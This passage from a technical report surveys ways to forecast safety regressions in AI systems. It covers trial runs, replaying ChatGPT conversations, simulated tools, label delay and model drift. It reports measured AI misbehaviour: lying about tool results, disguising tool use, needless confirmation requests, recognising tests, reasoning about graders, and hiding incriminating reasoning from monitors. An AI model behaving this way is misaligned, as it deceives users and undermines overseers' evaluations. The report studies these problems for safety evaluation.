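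By contrast, a 2025 study by Hahm and colleagues, which Plaut cites, found that ordinary training to improve agents' skills made them more likely to carry out harmful requests. The two results are compatible because Hahm and colleagues measured obedience to harmful requests, while Plaut mostly measured care with legitimate ones. For example, an agent could stay careful about deleting files and still become more willing to help someone steal.

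The training method may also explain part of the difference. Plaut used direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another and penalises it for moving too far from a reference model. In the second stage, the reference was the model already trained for safety, so the penalty helped to preserve that training. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers usually has no such penalty. Teams should therefore be wary of applying a forecaster built on one training method to another, and should forecast harmful requests and careless actions separately.

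## Using a few trial runs of the changed system

A team can also run the changed system briefly before release and extrapolate from the results. This takes more work than judging a change by its text, but far less than running every test. Most just-in-time defect predictors never run the program, and a short run might not add much, because a software fault often appears only with one particular input. AI systems are easier to sample because their misbehaviour is often spread thinly over many conversations, so any batch of ordinary conversations gives some evidence of how common it is. A developer can start sampling within minutes of editing a prompt or tool, but a fine-tune has to finish training first, so forecasts from its dataset are still useful.

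### What a clean trial rules out

Suppose the online shop's agent can now cancel small orders without staff approval, and the team wants to know how often it cancels an order that the customer wanted to keep. The team runs the changed agent n times and sees no wrong cancellations. If p is the true share of conversations with a wrong cancellation, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team can then work out which value of p would make a clean trial only 5% likely:

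(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After n clean runs, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table assumes that the agent handles 10,000 conversations a week.

| Clean runs | Rates ruled out | Wrong cancellations still possible per week | Chance of a clean trial if the true rate is 0.1% |
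|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Above 1.5% | Up to 150 | 82% |
| 2,000 | Above 0.15% | Up to 15 | 14% |
| 20,000 | Above 0.015% | 1 or 2 | Almost zero |

The more often a harmful change would cause failures, the more a clean trial should lower the risk score. For example, a predictor might give a change a 12% probability of harm. If harmful changes of this kind cause wrong cancellations in 1% of conversations and harmless ones cause none, a harmful change has a 13% chance of getting through 200 runs without a failure. A clean trial of 200 runs then lowers the probability of harm from 12% to 1.8%. If harmful changes cause wrong cancellations in 0.1% of conversations, the same clean trial lowers it only to 10%.

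The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Running the same 20 conversations ten times each doesn't produce 200 independent runs. The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only 90% of them, 200 clean runs rule out rates above 1.7% instead of 1.5%. The rule applies only when no run fails. If the old version already fails sometimes, the team has to compare two rates, which takes the much larger samples needed for labelling.

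### Running a few tests from each group

A team with a large test suite can choose its trial runs instead of drawing them at random. CASPER, a system by Muse and colleagues, does this for Mini-swe-agent, an agent that fixes bugs in Python programs. The test suite is SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 bug-fixing tasks.

CASPER needs one full run of the suite on the old version. From each task's log, it computes ten numbers describing how the agent worked, such as the share of its turns spent on testing, how often those tests failed and whether it kept editing the same file. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best groupings found so far, then divides the tasks into slices of 5 to 19. It looks for slices in which the tasks have similar numbers and the agent solved nearly all of them or nearly none. On average, more than 97% of the tasks in a slice had the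 same outcome, so CASPER lets a few tasks represent the rest.

After a change, CASPER runs between one and four tasks from each slice on the new version. For each slice it calculates

ΔFR = (failures after − failures before) / K,

where K is the number of tasks it ran from that slice. It also records K as a share of the slice's size, because a rise in failures is more convincing when it comes from most of the slice. Two random forests, trained on other changes with known outcomes, turn these two numbers into the probability that the slice got worse and the probability that it improved. CASPER lists the slices it classifies as worse first, then the improved ones, then the unchanged ones. Within each class, it puts the slices where the agent's way of working changed most at the top. With 52 slices, one task from each means 52 runs and four from each means 208, compared with 500 for the whole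 suite.

Muse and colleagues tested CASPER on two real revisions of Mini-swe-agent's prompt. The first changed the instructions for submitting finished work and renamed the submission command. The share of tasks solved fell from 56.4% to 50.6%, and 28 of the 52 slices got worse. The second replaced a strict text format for commands with ordinary tool calls. The share of tasks solved rose from 37.8% to 62.4%, but 12 of the 60 slices got worse, which a team watching only the total would have missed.

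Some of these regressions may be due to chance. The researchers counted a slice as worse after any rise in failures, even one extra failure among five tasks. They set the model's temperature to 0, which reduces random variation but may not remove it. They don't report how many slices would have seemed worse if they had run the old prompt twice.

The researchers scored the ranking by how quickly someone working down the list would find the slices that got worse. The table shows this score as the area under a curve, where higher is better. It includes two changes of model as well as the prompt revisions.

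| Change | Random order | One task per slice | Four tasks per slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt revision | 0.403 | 0.540 | 0.577 |
| Second prompt revision | 0.426 | 0.543 | 0.613 |
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 | 0.447 | 0.481 | 0.610 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.409 | 0.468 | 0.598 |

For the prompt revisions, a single task per slice gave more than half the improvement that four tasks gave, but it helped much less with the model changes.

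These results probably overstate how well the method works. For each change, the researchers tried 12 variants of the ranking and reported the best. For the switch between Claude models, the worst variant with three tasks per slice scored 0.367, below random order. The researchers also discarded slices at random until half of those left had got worse, whereas only 7 of the 52 slices had got worse after the Claude switch. They found no existing method to compare with, so the only baseline was random order. Ranking the slices by the number of new failures in the trial would have been a tougher comparison.

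To use CASPER for safety tests, a team would need different measurements of the agent's behaviour. The method would also suit common failures better than rare ones, because if an agent misbehaves in 1% of the conversations in a slice, four runs will show no misbehaviour 96% of the time.

### Replaying real conversations

Even a large test suite may not resemble what users ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses past conversations instead. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes information that identifies the users, and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The candidate model then writes the next reply in place of the old model's.

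An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks each reply for 20 known kinds. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine involve misaligned actions, such as inventing the result of a tool call. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast for the new model. After release, the researchers test the forecast by applying the same graders to real replies. The method simulates only one reply per conversation, because simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

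The study covered GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made blind. The researchers registered them before the release and revised them afterwards, but before looking at the real outcomes. They made the other forecasts retrospectively.

A new model is a much bigger change than a typical prompt edit, and the study didn't test edits separately. But the procedure is easy to apply to them. A team can replay the same conversations with the old and new prompts and compare the replies.

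### How accurate the forecasts were

The forecasts usually got the direction of large changes right. Williams and colleagues compared them with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had already made earlier models misbehave. Thirteen of the comparable rates of harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between one release and the next. The simulation's forecasts got the direction right for 12 of these (92%), and the usual tests did for 7 (54%). For GPT-5.4, the scores were four out of four and two out of four.

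Three of the challenging prompts' six errors were in the extremism category, where no model failed any prompt, so the test predicted no change. Without that category, the challenging prompts would still trail, with seven out of ten correct against nine, but this gap rests on few cases.

The simulation also estimates the actual rate of each misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

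| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was closer than a guess that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 for the first three, but further off for the last three. Calculator hacking means using the browser tool to do a sum while acting as if that were a web search. The simulation suggested that this behavior would almost disappear, but its rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

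Williams and colleagues had registered a test of whether the simulation would beat the guess of no change, and it failed. They scored each forecast by

L = −[k ln p + (N − k) ln(1 − p)] / N,

where p is the forecast rate and k is the number of misbehaving replies among N real ones. A lower L means that the forecast made the real count less surprising. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Common misbehaviours affect L most. The simulation's success with lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its failure with fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

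The simulation did better when there was a real change to detect. It beat the guess of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is a problem for a team with a base rate of 2%, because most of its changes will make no difference. For those changes, the guess of no change is very hard to beat, and errors in the simulation would produce many false alarms.

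A team can avoid some of the false alarms by running both versions in the same trial environment. The simulated harassment rate was 37.6 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Both figures were too low, but the small difference between them correctly suggested that little had changed. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 would have wrongly suggested a large improvement.

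### Unfaithful environments and shifting traffic

A forecast can go wrong because the trial environment differs from the real one, or because users start to ask for different things. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer a sample of its own users' conversations again. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate then splits into two parts:

A/C = (A/B) × (B/C).

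A is the forecast, the rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's conversations. B is the rate when GPT-5.4 answers its own users' conversations in the trial environment, and C is its real rate. A/B measures the effect of using different conversations, and B/C measures the effect of an unfaithful environment. With hypothetical rates of 12, 8 and 16, the older conversations raise the forecast by a factor of 1.5 and the environment halves it. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is 75% of the real rate.

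In the real data, the environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched real use perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they had generated the replies with different software from the kind that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this. Any team can run a similar check before a release by replaying the current version's conversations and comparing the resulting rate with the known real one.

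Changes in traffic also affect the rate of misbehaviour. For the typical category, this rate varied more from week to week within one release than between consecutive releases, although the largest changes were between releases. A team that compares complaints from the weeks before and after a change could easily mistake an ordinary fluctuation for an effect of the change. Replaying the same conversations with both versions avoids this, and using the most recent conversations probably makes the forecast more accurate.

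However, OpenAI also updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during these releases, so some of the variation within a release may come from prompt changes. The published analysis can't separate these effects from shifts in what users asked. A dated log of every prompt change would let researchers try to separate them.

A new product has no past conversations to replay, so its developers may have to use conversations from elsewhere. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with older models in 2023 and 2024. Predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. Forecasts made with WildChat correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate analysis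 of WildChat, OpenAI found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Forecasts this rough can separate common problems from rare ones, but they are unlikely to reveal the effect of a single prompt edit.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are harder to replay because they act on things outside the conversation. It is often impossible to rebuild every file, database and website as it was at the time, and running an untested agent on live systems could cause the harm the trial is meant to predict.

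OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 recorded tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. GPT-5.5 was the candidate and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. The simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their responses, and read-only versions of network services. For example, if the candidate made the same call as in the original run, the simulator could return the same result.

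To measure realism, the researchers used another copy of GPT-5.4 as a judge, showing it a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asking it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids, and 49.5% when it had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own recorded tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were close to those with the real tools. Because the judge and the imitator were the same model, they may have overlooked some of the same flaws.

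The approach is probably weakest when the tools change. The original run and the database contain responses from the old tools, so they offer little help with a tool the agent has never called. For the online shop, letting the agent cancel orders in a copy of the order database would be safer than having a language model simulate the results.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

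### Models that recognise a test

Trial runs can mislead if the model behaves better when a run looks like a test. OpenAI has reported that this already affects the results of some alignment evaluations. A change could look safe because it made the model better at recognising tests or made the trial easier to recognise as one.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different trials were as tests by asking GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as real use or a test. It classified 99% to 100% of records from conventional evaluations as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It classified only 5.4% of real conversations as tests and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones.

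The researchers also looked for metagaming, their term for a model's reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor it. Metagaming appeared in 62% to 76% of runs in conventional alignment evaluations and in 0.12% of real conversations. The rate in the simulation was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one. Replaying real conversations therefore removes most of the clues that the model is being tested, at least for this model.

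According to a reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tool errors and files that change unexpectedly also seem to make models suspect a test, in both real and simulated runs. A poorly simulated tool could produce more of these errors than the real one.

The results for GPT-5.2 may not hold for newer models. Transformer, a news site that covers AI, reported that GPT-6 Astra mentioned much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol that it was being tested. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that this severely limited the value of its tests. OpenAI's system card also lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results, and reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the graders in the coding simulation relied on that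 reasoning, serious flags could have fallen partly because misbehaviour had become harder to see.

### Failures too rare for a trial

Some failures are too rare to turn up even in a very large trial. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages.

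Finding an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour takes more than one example. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. Ten cases are nearly certain if the true rate is about 3 in 100,000, which would produce 20 on average. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations, which is evidence against new misbehaviour above this rate if the audit is as reliable as they assumed. The only direct evidence of its reliability is that, in retrospect, it would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour was fairly common.

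A team can reach lower rates by sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for their true frequency, which Williams and colleagues suggest as a future improvement. The overall failure rate is

r = Σ wₖrₖ,

where wₖ is the share of real conversations in group k and rₖ is the failure rate in that group. Suppose 2% of the shop's conversations involve a cancellation and wrong cancellations can't happen in the others. A random trial of 2,000 runs would include only about 40 relevant conversations. If the team instead runs 2,000 conversations about cancellations and all are clean, the failure rate among them is below 0.15%, and the rate across all conversations is below 0.003%. A random trial would need 100,000 clean runs to show the same thing.

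A few trial runs help only if the team knows which behaviors to test. Conversations recorded before an agent could cancel orders may contain few cancellation requests, so replaying them would hardly test the new permission. The team would have to write such requests itself.

Past incidents are another source of risky cases. After several incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of a new model that works on long tasks and built tests from the failures it had seen. It found that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

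### Replaying recorded agent runs

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a way to turn a single incident into a repeatable test. Developers mark the points where their agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses what to do next, and Chronicle records the input and output at each point. Developers can later replay the run, using the recorded output at some points and running new code at others.

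In one example, a customer asked to sell about $1,000 worth of shares, but the agent sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The replay passes the model's recorded mistake to the current version of the trading tool. If somebody has removed the limit on large trades, the sale goes through again and the test fails. An ordinary test that returns the tool's recorded output wouldn't detect the missing limit, because it never runs the tool.

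Chawla and Koul tried this on six such incidents, including an oversized refund and a deleted production file. In all six, the test failed on the unsafe tool and passed on the repaired one. They then made 192 small alterations to the code of the repaired tools. The tests detected 51 of them, and none of the other 141 let the recorded unsafe action through. However, the tests could not have detected 110 of those 141 with these recordings, mostly because the recorded request didn't depend on the altered code. For instance, a limit raised from $5,000 to $50,000 would still block a $190,000 sale. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests themselves and used a simulated model, so the study shows that the mechanism works but not how many real faults it would find.

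Replay suits changes to a tool's code or its approval rules, because the recorded model output still applies. The six tests together took less than four milliseconds, so a team could run them on every change. A prompt edit or a fine-tune changes the model's decisions, so the team has to run the model live. If the new version takes a different path through the task, the later recordings may no longer fit. A single pass also proves little when the model's choices vary, so the team would have to repeat the incident many times and count the failures.

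## Training when labels arrive late and the system keeps changing

Trial runs miss some harmful changes, and a team may learn about these only weeks later, from complaints or an incident. Until then, a harmful change looks like a harmless one in the log. Software researchers call the time between a change and the discovery of its harm "label delay" or "verification latency". If a team trains its predictor on very recent changes, many of the harmful ones will have the wrong label. Waiting improves the labels but makes the training data older, and the system may drift in the meantime. Drift means that different changes become harmful, or that the same features no longer indicate the same risk.

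### How long to wait before calling a change safe

Suppose the invented team takes 45 days on average to discover that a change was harmful, and that an undiscovered regression is equally likely to come to light on any given day. The delays then follow an exponential distribution, and the share of harmful changes still undiscovered after w days is

e^(−w/45).

If the team labels a change safe after 30 days without a problem, it will mislabel 51% of the harmful changes. Waiting 90 days reduces this to 14%. Both figures assume that the team takes 45 days on average to discover that a change is harmful. Anthropic took between 4 and 34 days to reverse its three damaging changes to Claude Code, but a product with fewer users would probably get fewer complaints and take longer.

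Many of these errors are temporary, because the team can correct a label when it discovers the harm. Their effect on training therefore depends on how far back the data go. The table shows the share of harmful changes in the training data that are mislabeled.

| Wait | Still undiscovered when the wait ends | Wrong labels in 90 days of data | Wrong labels in a year of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 43% | 12% |
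| 30 days | 51% | 22% | 6% |
| 90 days | 14% | 6% | 2% |

A team whose system is stable can train on a year of data and wait only a short time before counting a change as safe. A team that trusts only data from the last few months has to accept many wrong labels if it waits a short time, or data that are already three months old if it waits 90 days. If its supplier releases a new base model every 120 days, a 90-day wait means that three-quarters of the time until the next release has passed before the team can count any change made on the current model as safe.

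Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, combine delay and drift in one number,

ρ = Δ/W,

where Δ is the label delay and W is the time the drift takes to run its course. If users' habits change gradually over 90 days, a 45-day delay gives a ρ of 0.5, and many labels arrive while they are still relevant. If a supplier replaces the model overnight, ρ is 45, and nearly all the labels that arrive in the following weeks describe the old system.

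### Predict, queue, release the label, update

In online defect prediction, the predictor keeps learning as commits arrive. Monteiro, Cabral and Oliveira (2025), in *CodeFlowLM*, use a procedure that an AI team could copy with few alterations:

1. **Predict.** When a developer submits a commit, the predictor scores it using only what it has learned so far.
2. **Queue.** The commit waits in a queue, because nobody yet knows whether it is harmful.
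3. **Release the label.** If a bug fix points to the commit, it enters the training pool as defect-inducing straight away. If 90 days pass without one, it enters as clean.
4. **Update.** The system groups commits into batches of 50 and trains the predictor further after each batch. If a fix later exposes a commit that had entered as clean, the system corrects its label for the next round.

At eight changes per working day, the invented team would fill a batch of 50 in a little over six working days. On average, one of the 50 would be harmful.

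Harmful changes enter the training pool as soon as they are discovered, but harmless ones always wait 90 days, which can mislead a predictor after a new model arrives. About ten of the invented team's changes from the last 90 days are harmful, and the team will have discovered about six of them. None of the roughly 480 harmless changes from the same period will have entered the pool. If the team switched to a new base model 90 days ago, every training example from that model is a regression, so a predictor that takes the model version as an input will learn to treat any change to the new model as dangerous. The team can avoid this by holding back the known regressions until the harmless changes from the same dates can enter the pool.

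Alternatively, the team can count every change with no known regression as safe from the start and give extra weight to the regressions it has found. Under the delay formula, the team finds 49% of regressions within 30 days, so a known regression in a 30-day-old change would count about twice. This uses the newest data, but it requires a good estimate of the delays, and the weights become very large for changes only a few days old.

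Awad and Sengar tested another use of the queue, which is to score the waiting cases again each time the predictor learns from new labels. They tried this with 15 classifiers on six artificial and six real data streams, including card fraud and electricity prices. Rescoring recovered the accuracy lost to label delay when the data were drifting, but made no difference when the data were stable. Rescoring is useful to an AI team because a prompt edit from three weeks ago is probably still live. If the edit's risk score jumps, the team can test it again before users discover the harm.

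### Late labels in software projects

Cabral and colleagues showed in 2019 that the share of defect-inducing commits rises and falls over a project's life, and that ignoring label delay makes predictors look better than they are. Their method, ORB, repeats defect-inducing commits in the training data so that the predictor doesn't learn to label every commit clean. When the predictions become lopsided, ORB changes how often it repeats those commits. Monteiro and colleagues summarise this work and a 2023 study by Cabral and Minku, who found delays ranging from days to more than 11 years. No practical waiting period would therefore be long enough to reveal every harmful change, and the exponential formula underestimates the longest delays.

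Cabral and Minku's method monitors the predictor's scores on unlabeled commits and adapts before the labels arrive. Across ten GitHub projects, it performed better and more steadily than ORB. A team that copies ORB will need to recalibrate its probabilities, because repeating the harmful examples makes harm look more common than it is. The repetition may also bring little benefit. Awad and Sengar found that methods that add extra examples of the rare class outperformed re-scoring the cases still awaiting labels in only one of their real-data settings.

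KG-Commit, by Hesamolhokama and colleagues, tests the waiting gap most directly. It compares its usual gap of 50 commits with gaps of 0, 10, 25, 100 and 200. Macro-F1 hardly changed, except for a modest effect in Zookeeper, the smallest project. The paper cites a 2015 paper by Tan and colleagues among the earlier work on such gaps.

This result is only partly reassuring because the experiment measures the effect of older training data but not the effect of labelling harmful commits as clean. When a label appears after the gap, it is the final one from the finished dataset, even if nobody had found the bug by then. The length of the gap also varies by project. At the average pace, 50 commits take about 10 days in Camel and nearly nine months in Zookeeper. Ten days would rarely be enough to find most of the bugs in a real project. An AI team should measure its gap in days and train on the labels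 it had on each date.

A team can also shorten the delay by checking suspicious changes immediately. Monteiro and colleagues report that Song and colleagues (2023) simulated developers who inspected every commit that the predictor flagged. The quick feedback markedly improved the predictor, even when the simulated developers skipped some flagged commits and made mistakes. For AI systems, a large test soon after release could replace the inspection. The team should also test some unflagged changes, or it will be slow to learn about risks it doesn't already suspect.

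### How quickly software predictors age

McIntosh and Kamei (2018), in *Are Fix-Inducing Changes a Moving Target?*, studied 37,524 changes from Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and OpenStack, a cloud computing platform. They divided each project's history into periods of three or six months, trained a logistic regression on one period and tested it on later ones. AUROC and Brier scores were considerably worse a year after training. Predictors trained on all earlier periods didn't stay accurate any longer than those trained on one.

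The importance of each group of features also fluctuated. Size was usually the most important, but the predictors consistently over- or underestimated how much size and code review would matter later. McIntosh and Kamei recommend retraining with data from the last three months. They recommend using at least six months of data to decide what developers should do differently, so that the advice doesn't depend on one unusual period.

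The result doesn't hold for every project. Jahanshahi, Jothimani and colleagues (2021), in *Does chronology matter in JIT defect prediction?*, found the same decline when they reanalysed Qt and OpenStack, but no consistent decline in Mozilla, PostgreSQL and two Eclipse projects with either random forests or logistic regression. In the Eclipse JDT data, a predictor trained on the second half-year had an AUROC of 0.69 on the seventh, compared with 0.73 for one trained on the sixth, but such differences did not form a clear pattern across projects. The importance of the features still fluctuated. They note that these four projects were not evolving as rapidly as Qt and OpenStack.

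Wrong labels might also make a predictor seem to age. Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles (2020), in *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!*, checked this by reading 1,880 OpenStack bug reports by hand. They removed bugs with causes outside the project and retrained the predictors. AUROC became more stable, but the predictors still lost power after a year, so these bugs don't fully explain the decline.

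An AI system that gets a new base model several times a year is probably more like Qt and OpenStack than the slower projects. This is an analogy, because nobody has measured how quickly a predictor of safety regressions loses accuracy.

### What drifts in an AI system

A software project drifts mainly because its own developers change it, but much of the drift in an AI system comes from outside the team, and some of it is not recorded in the log.

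| What changes | Example | How the team can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The team moves its shop agent to a new model, which reads "settle each request quickly" more literally | The log records the model version |
| Supplier's silent updates | The model keeps its name but starts to refuse different requests | Only by testing it regularly |
| Users | A sale brings in customers who ask for more refunds | The mix of conversations shifts |
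| Evaluation suite | The team adds a test for sycophancy | The log records the version of the tests |

Of the OpenStack bugs that Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues read, 11.3% had outside causes, such as a change in another company's interface or in what users required. No commit in the project had introduced these bugs, but the automatic labelling still attributed each to a commit. An AI team can make the same mistake by blaming a prompt edit for misbehaviour that rose the following week because the supplier silently updated the model. Running the old and new prompts side by side on the current model would show that the edit was not the cause.

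Users can also affect the labels, and may explain some of the weekly swings in ChatGPT's misbehaviour. A new permission to issue refunds may do little harm in a quiet month and a lot during a sale. The team's features describe the change but not the customers, so a predictor would have identical inputs for both cases despite their different outcomes.

New tests change what counts as a regression. Suppose the invented team adds a sycophancy test in June and the share of changes labelled harmful rises from 2% to 4%. A predictor that takes the date as an input would learn that changes became riskier in June, although the team may be editing its prompts as carefully as before. To address this, the team can run the new test on some of the old versions, or at least store the test version with every label. Updating the model that grades the answers can cause the same problem.

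Some drift can't be detected until the labels arrive. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) added artificial drift to a dataset of about 590,000 transactions, some of them fraudulent, and hid the labels for 30 to 180 days. Monitoring without labels always detected the drift when it changed what the transactions looked like, but never when it changed only their connection with fraud. An unannounced model update causes the second kind of drift, because developers keep submitting the same sorts of edits while the effects of those edits change.

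The team can still monitor the model directly by sending it the same prompts every day and counting some common behaviour. If the model normally refuses 20% of 400 fixed requests, the daily figure will vary by chance between about 16% and 24% on most days, so a jump to 30% would stand out the next morning. Counting rare misbehaviour can't reveal a change as quickly, since a rise from 1.0% to 1.5% would be too small to distinguish from chance. The alarm shows only that the model has changed, and the team then has to find out whether its old labels still apply.

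### The same prompt after a model update

*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) tested how OpenAI's model updates affected prompts that hadn't changed. The study used four prompts that asked a model to classify text as toxic or non-toxic, and ran them on five GPT-3.5 models that OpenAI had released over 18 months. The texts were 1,000 online comments and 174 GitHub discussions. Each pairing of an older model with a newer one counted as an update, which gave ten updates and 80 comparisons across the prompts and datasets. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the comparisons, and about 70% of those falls were larger than 5%.

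An update often helped one prompt and hurt another. The table shows accuracy on the online comments for three of the prompts and four of the models, in order of release. OpenAI automatically moved users of the general name gpt-3.5-turbo from the March version to the June version.

| Prompt | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo, March 2023 | gpt-3.5-turbo, June 2023 | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
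| Short instruction | 86.2% | 76.7% | 67.1% | 68.8% |
| Detailed instruction | 93.8% | 91.5% | 92.8% | 73.3% |
| Short instruction with two examples | 93.3% | 73.3% | 77.4% | 82.0% |

Replacing the two examples with a detailed instruction would have helped on each of the first three models and hurt on the last. The label for this edit therefore depends on the model, and so does the meaning of a predictor's features. For example, "adds a detailed instruction" could indicate safety on one model and danger on the next.

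Only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, so labeling every comment non-toxic would be 95.9% accurate, better than any prompt on any model. The drops in accuracy on these comments therefore come mostly from false alarms. In the GitHub discussions, by contrast, 90% of the answers that changed from right to wrong involved toxic text, although only 42.5% of the discussions were toxic. A moderation system that used these prompts would have started to miss abuse it had previously caught.

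The developers also could not have found most of the vulnerable cases by looking for uncertain answers. Ma and colleagues repeated each question 20 times with some randomness, and 63.8% of the regressions involved cases where all 20 answers agreed. With the detailed instruction, the update from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 made 1.8% of the previously correct answers wrong, even though it raised accuracy on the comments by 7.7 percentage points.

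Later but more limited evidence suggests that the problem persists. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, from Opus 3 to Opus 4.6, and ran each prompt three to five times. Authentication and database code stayed fairly stable across models, but output varied more on tasks that required a strict format. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and others added explanations when the prompt asked for code only. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers took this as a sign of an unannounced update, but the failure could also be chance, because some prompts passed in one run and failed in another on the same model.

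Chishti and colleagues also cite two larger cases. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran as written fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, though extra formatting around correct code was enough to make it fail. In 2025, Anthropic reported three faults in its infrastructure that had degraded Claude's answers without any change to the interface developers used. At its worst point, one of these faults misrouted 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

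These studies of programming and text classification show that a prompt's performance can depend heavily on the model, which is a good reason to expect that safety labels can too. None of them measured whether an edit that was safe on one model became unsafe on the next.

### Which past changes to train on

Suppose the invented team has kept its log for two years, uses a 90-day wait, and switched to a new base model 60 days ago. The table includes only regressions from changes whose wait has ended.

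| Training data | Known regressions | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last six months | About 9 | Closest to the current system | Very few regressions, all from the old model |
| All history | About 69 | The most examples of its own | Outdated patterns may mislead |
| All history, with recent changes weighted more | About 69, but older ones count less | A compromise between the first two | Someone has to choose the weights |
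| Own history plus other teams' changes | More than 69 | Helps teams with short logs | Other systems and definitions of harm differ |
| Only changes since the new model | None | No outdated patterns | Nothing to learn from for the first 90 days |

One option is to train only on a recent window of changes. The results from Qt and OpenStack favour recent data, and Jahanshahi and colleagues confirmed this for the same two projects. But those projects had thousands of changes in a short period. The invented team has nine regressions, too few for even one feature under the rule of thumb of ten regressions per feature. According to Monteiro and colleagues' summary, Li and colleagues (2024) studied ten projects and found no consistent difference between windows of different lengths, such as two and six months.

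In the four slower projects, Jahanshahi and colleagues got slightly better rankings by training on all the available data than on a single six-month period. AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.75 in Eclipse JDT and from 0.80 to 0.82 in Mozilla, with similar gains in the other two. Brier scores, where lower is better, improved in two projects and worsened in two. The scores are hard to interpret because the researchers balanced the classes by removing many clean commits from the training data, which inflates the predicted probabilities. Mozilla's best score was 0.15, while always predicting its 5% base rate would score about 0.05.

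**Weighting.** Jahanshahi and colleagues also kept all of the newest period and progressively smaller random samples of the older ones (with five periods, 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%). This appeared to give the best Brier scores of the three approaches, while the differences in AUROC were insignificant. It is a sensible default for a team that doesn't know how fast its system drifts, though all the evidence comes from software.

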